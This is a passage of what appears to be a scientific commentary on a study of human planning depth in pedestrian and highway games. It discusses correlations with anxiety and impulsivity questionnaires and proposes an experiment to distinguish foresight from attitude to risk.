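The questionnaires give limited help in interpreting planning depth. More anxious people varied less in inferred depth (correlation about $-0.30$, $p=0.033$), but this weakened to $-0.23$ ($p=0.108$) after the researchers controlled for game scores. On the highway, more impulsive people shifted further towards deeper policies near the vehicle ahead (correlation 0.42 after the same control). However, each person's shift reproduced only weakly between training runs. The pedestrian players also completed a task on choices under risk and ambiguity, but neither correlation used it. If people's behaviour near cars followed their choices in that task more closely than it followed their planning depth, that would favour an explanation based on risk.

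None of the seven models that Kim, Jeong and colleagues used for comparison was risk-sensitive, so their results don't show that changing foresight explains behaviour better than even a fixed attitude to risk. An experiment could separate foresight from attitude to risk by varying when the bad outcome arrives and whether it is certain. If a collision can happen only on the next step, even someone planning one step ahead would take it into account, so looking further ahead can't explain why a pedestrian becomes more careful after a loss. If stepping out now leads to a certain delay four steps later and can't cause a collision, how far ahead the pedestrian plans can still affect the choice, but attitude to risk can't.
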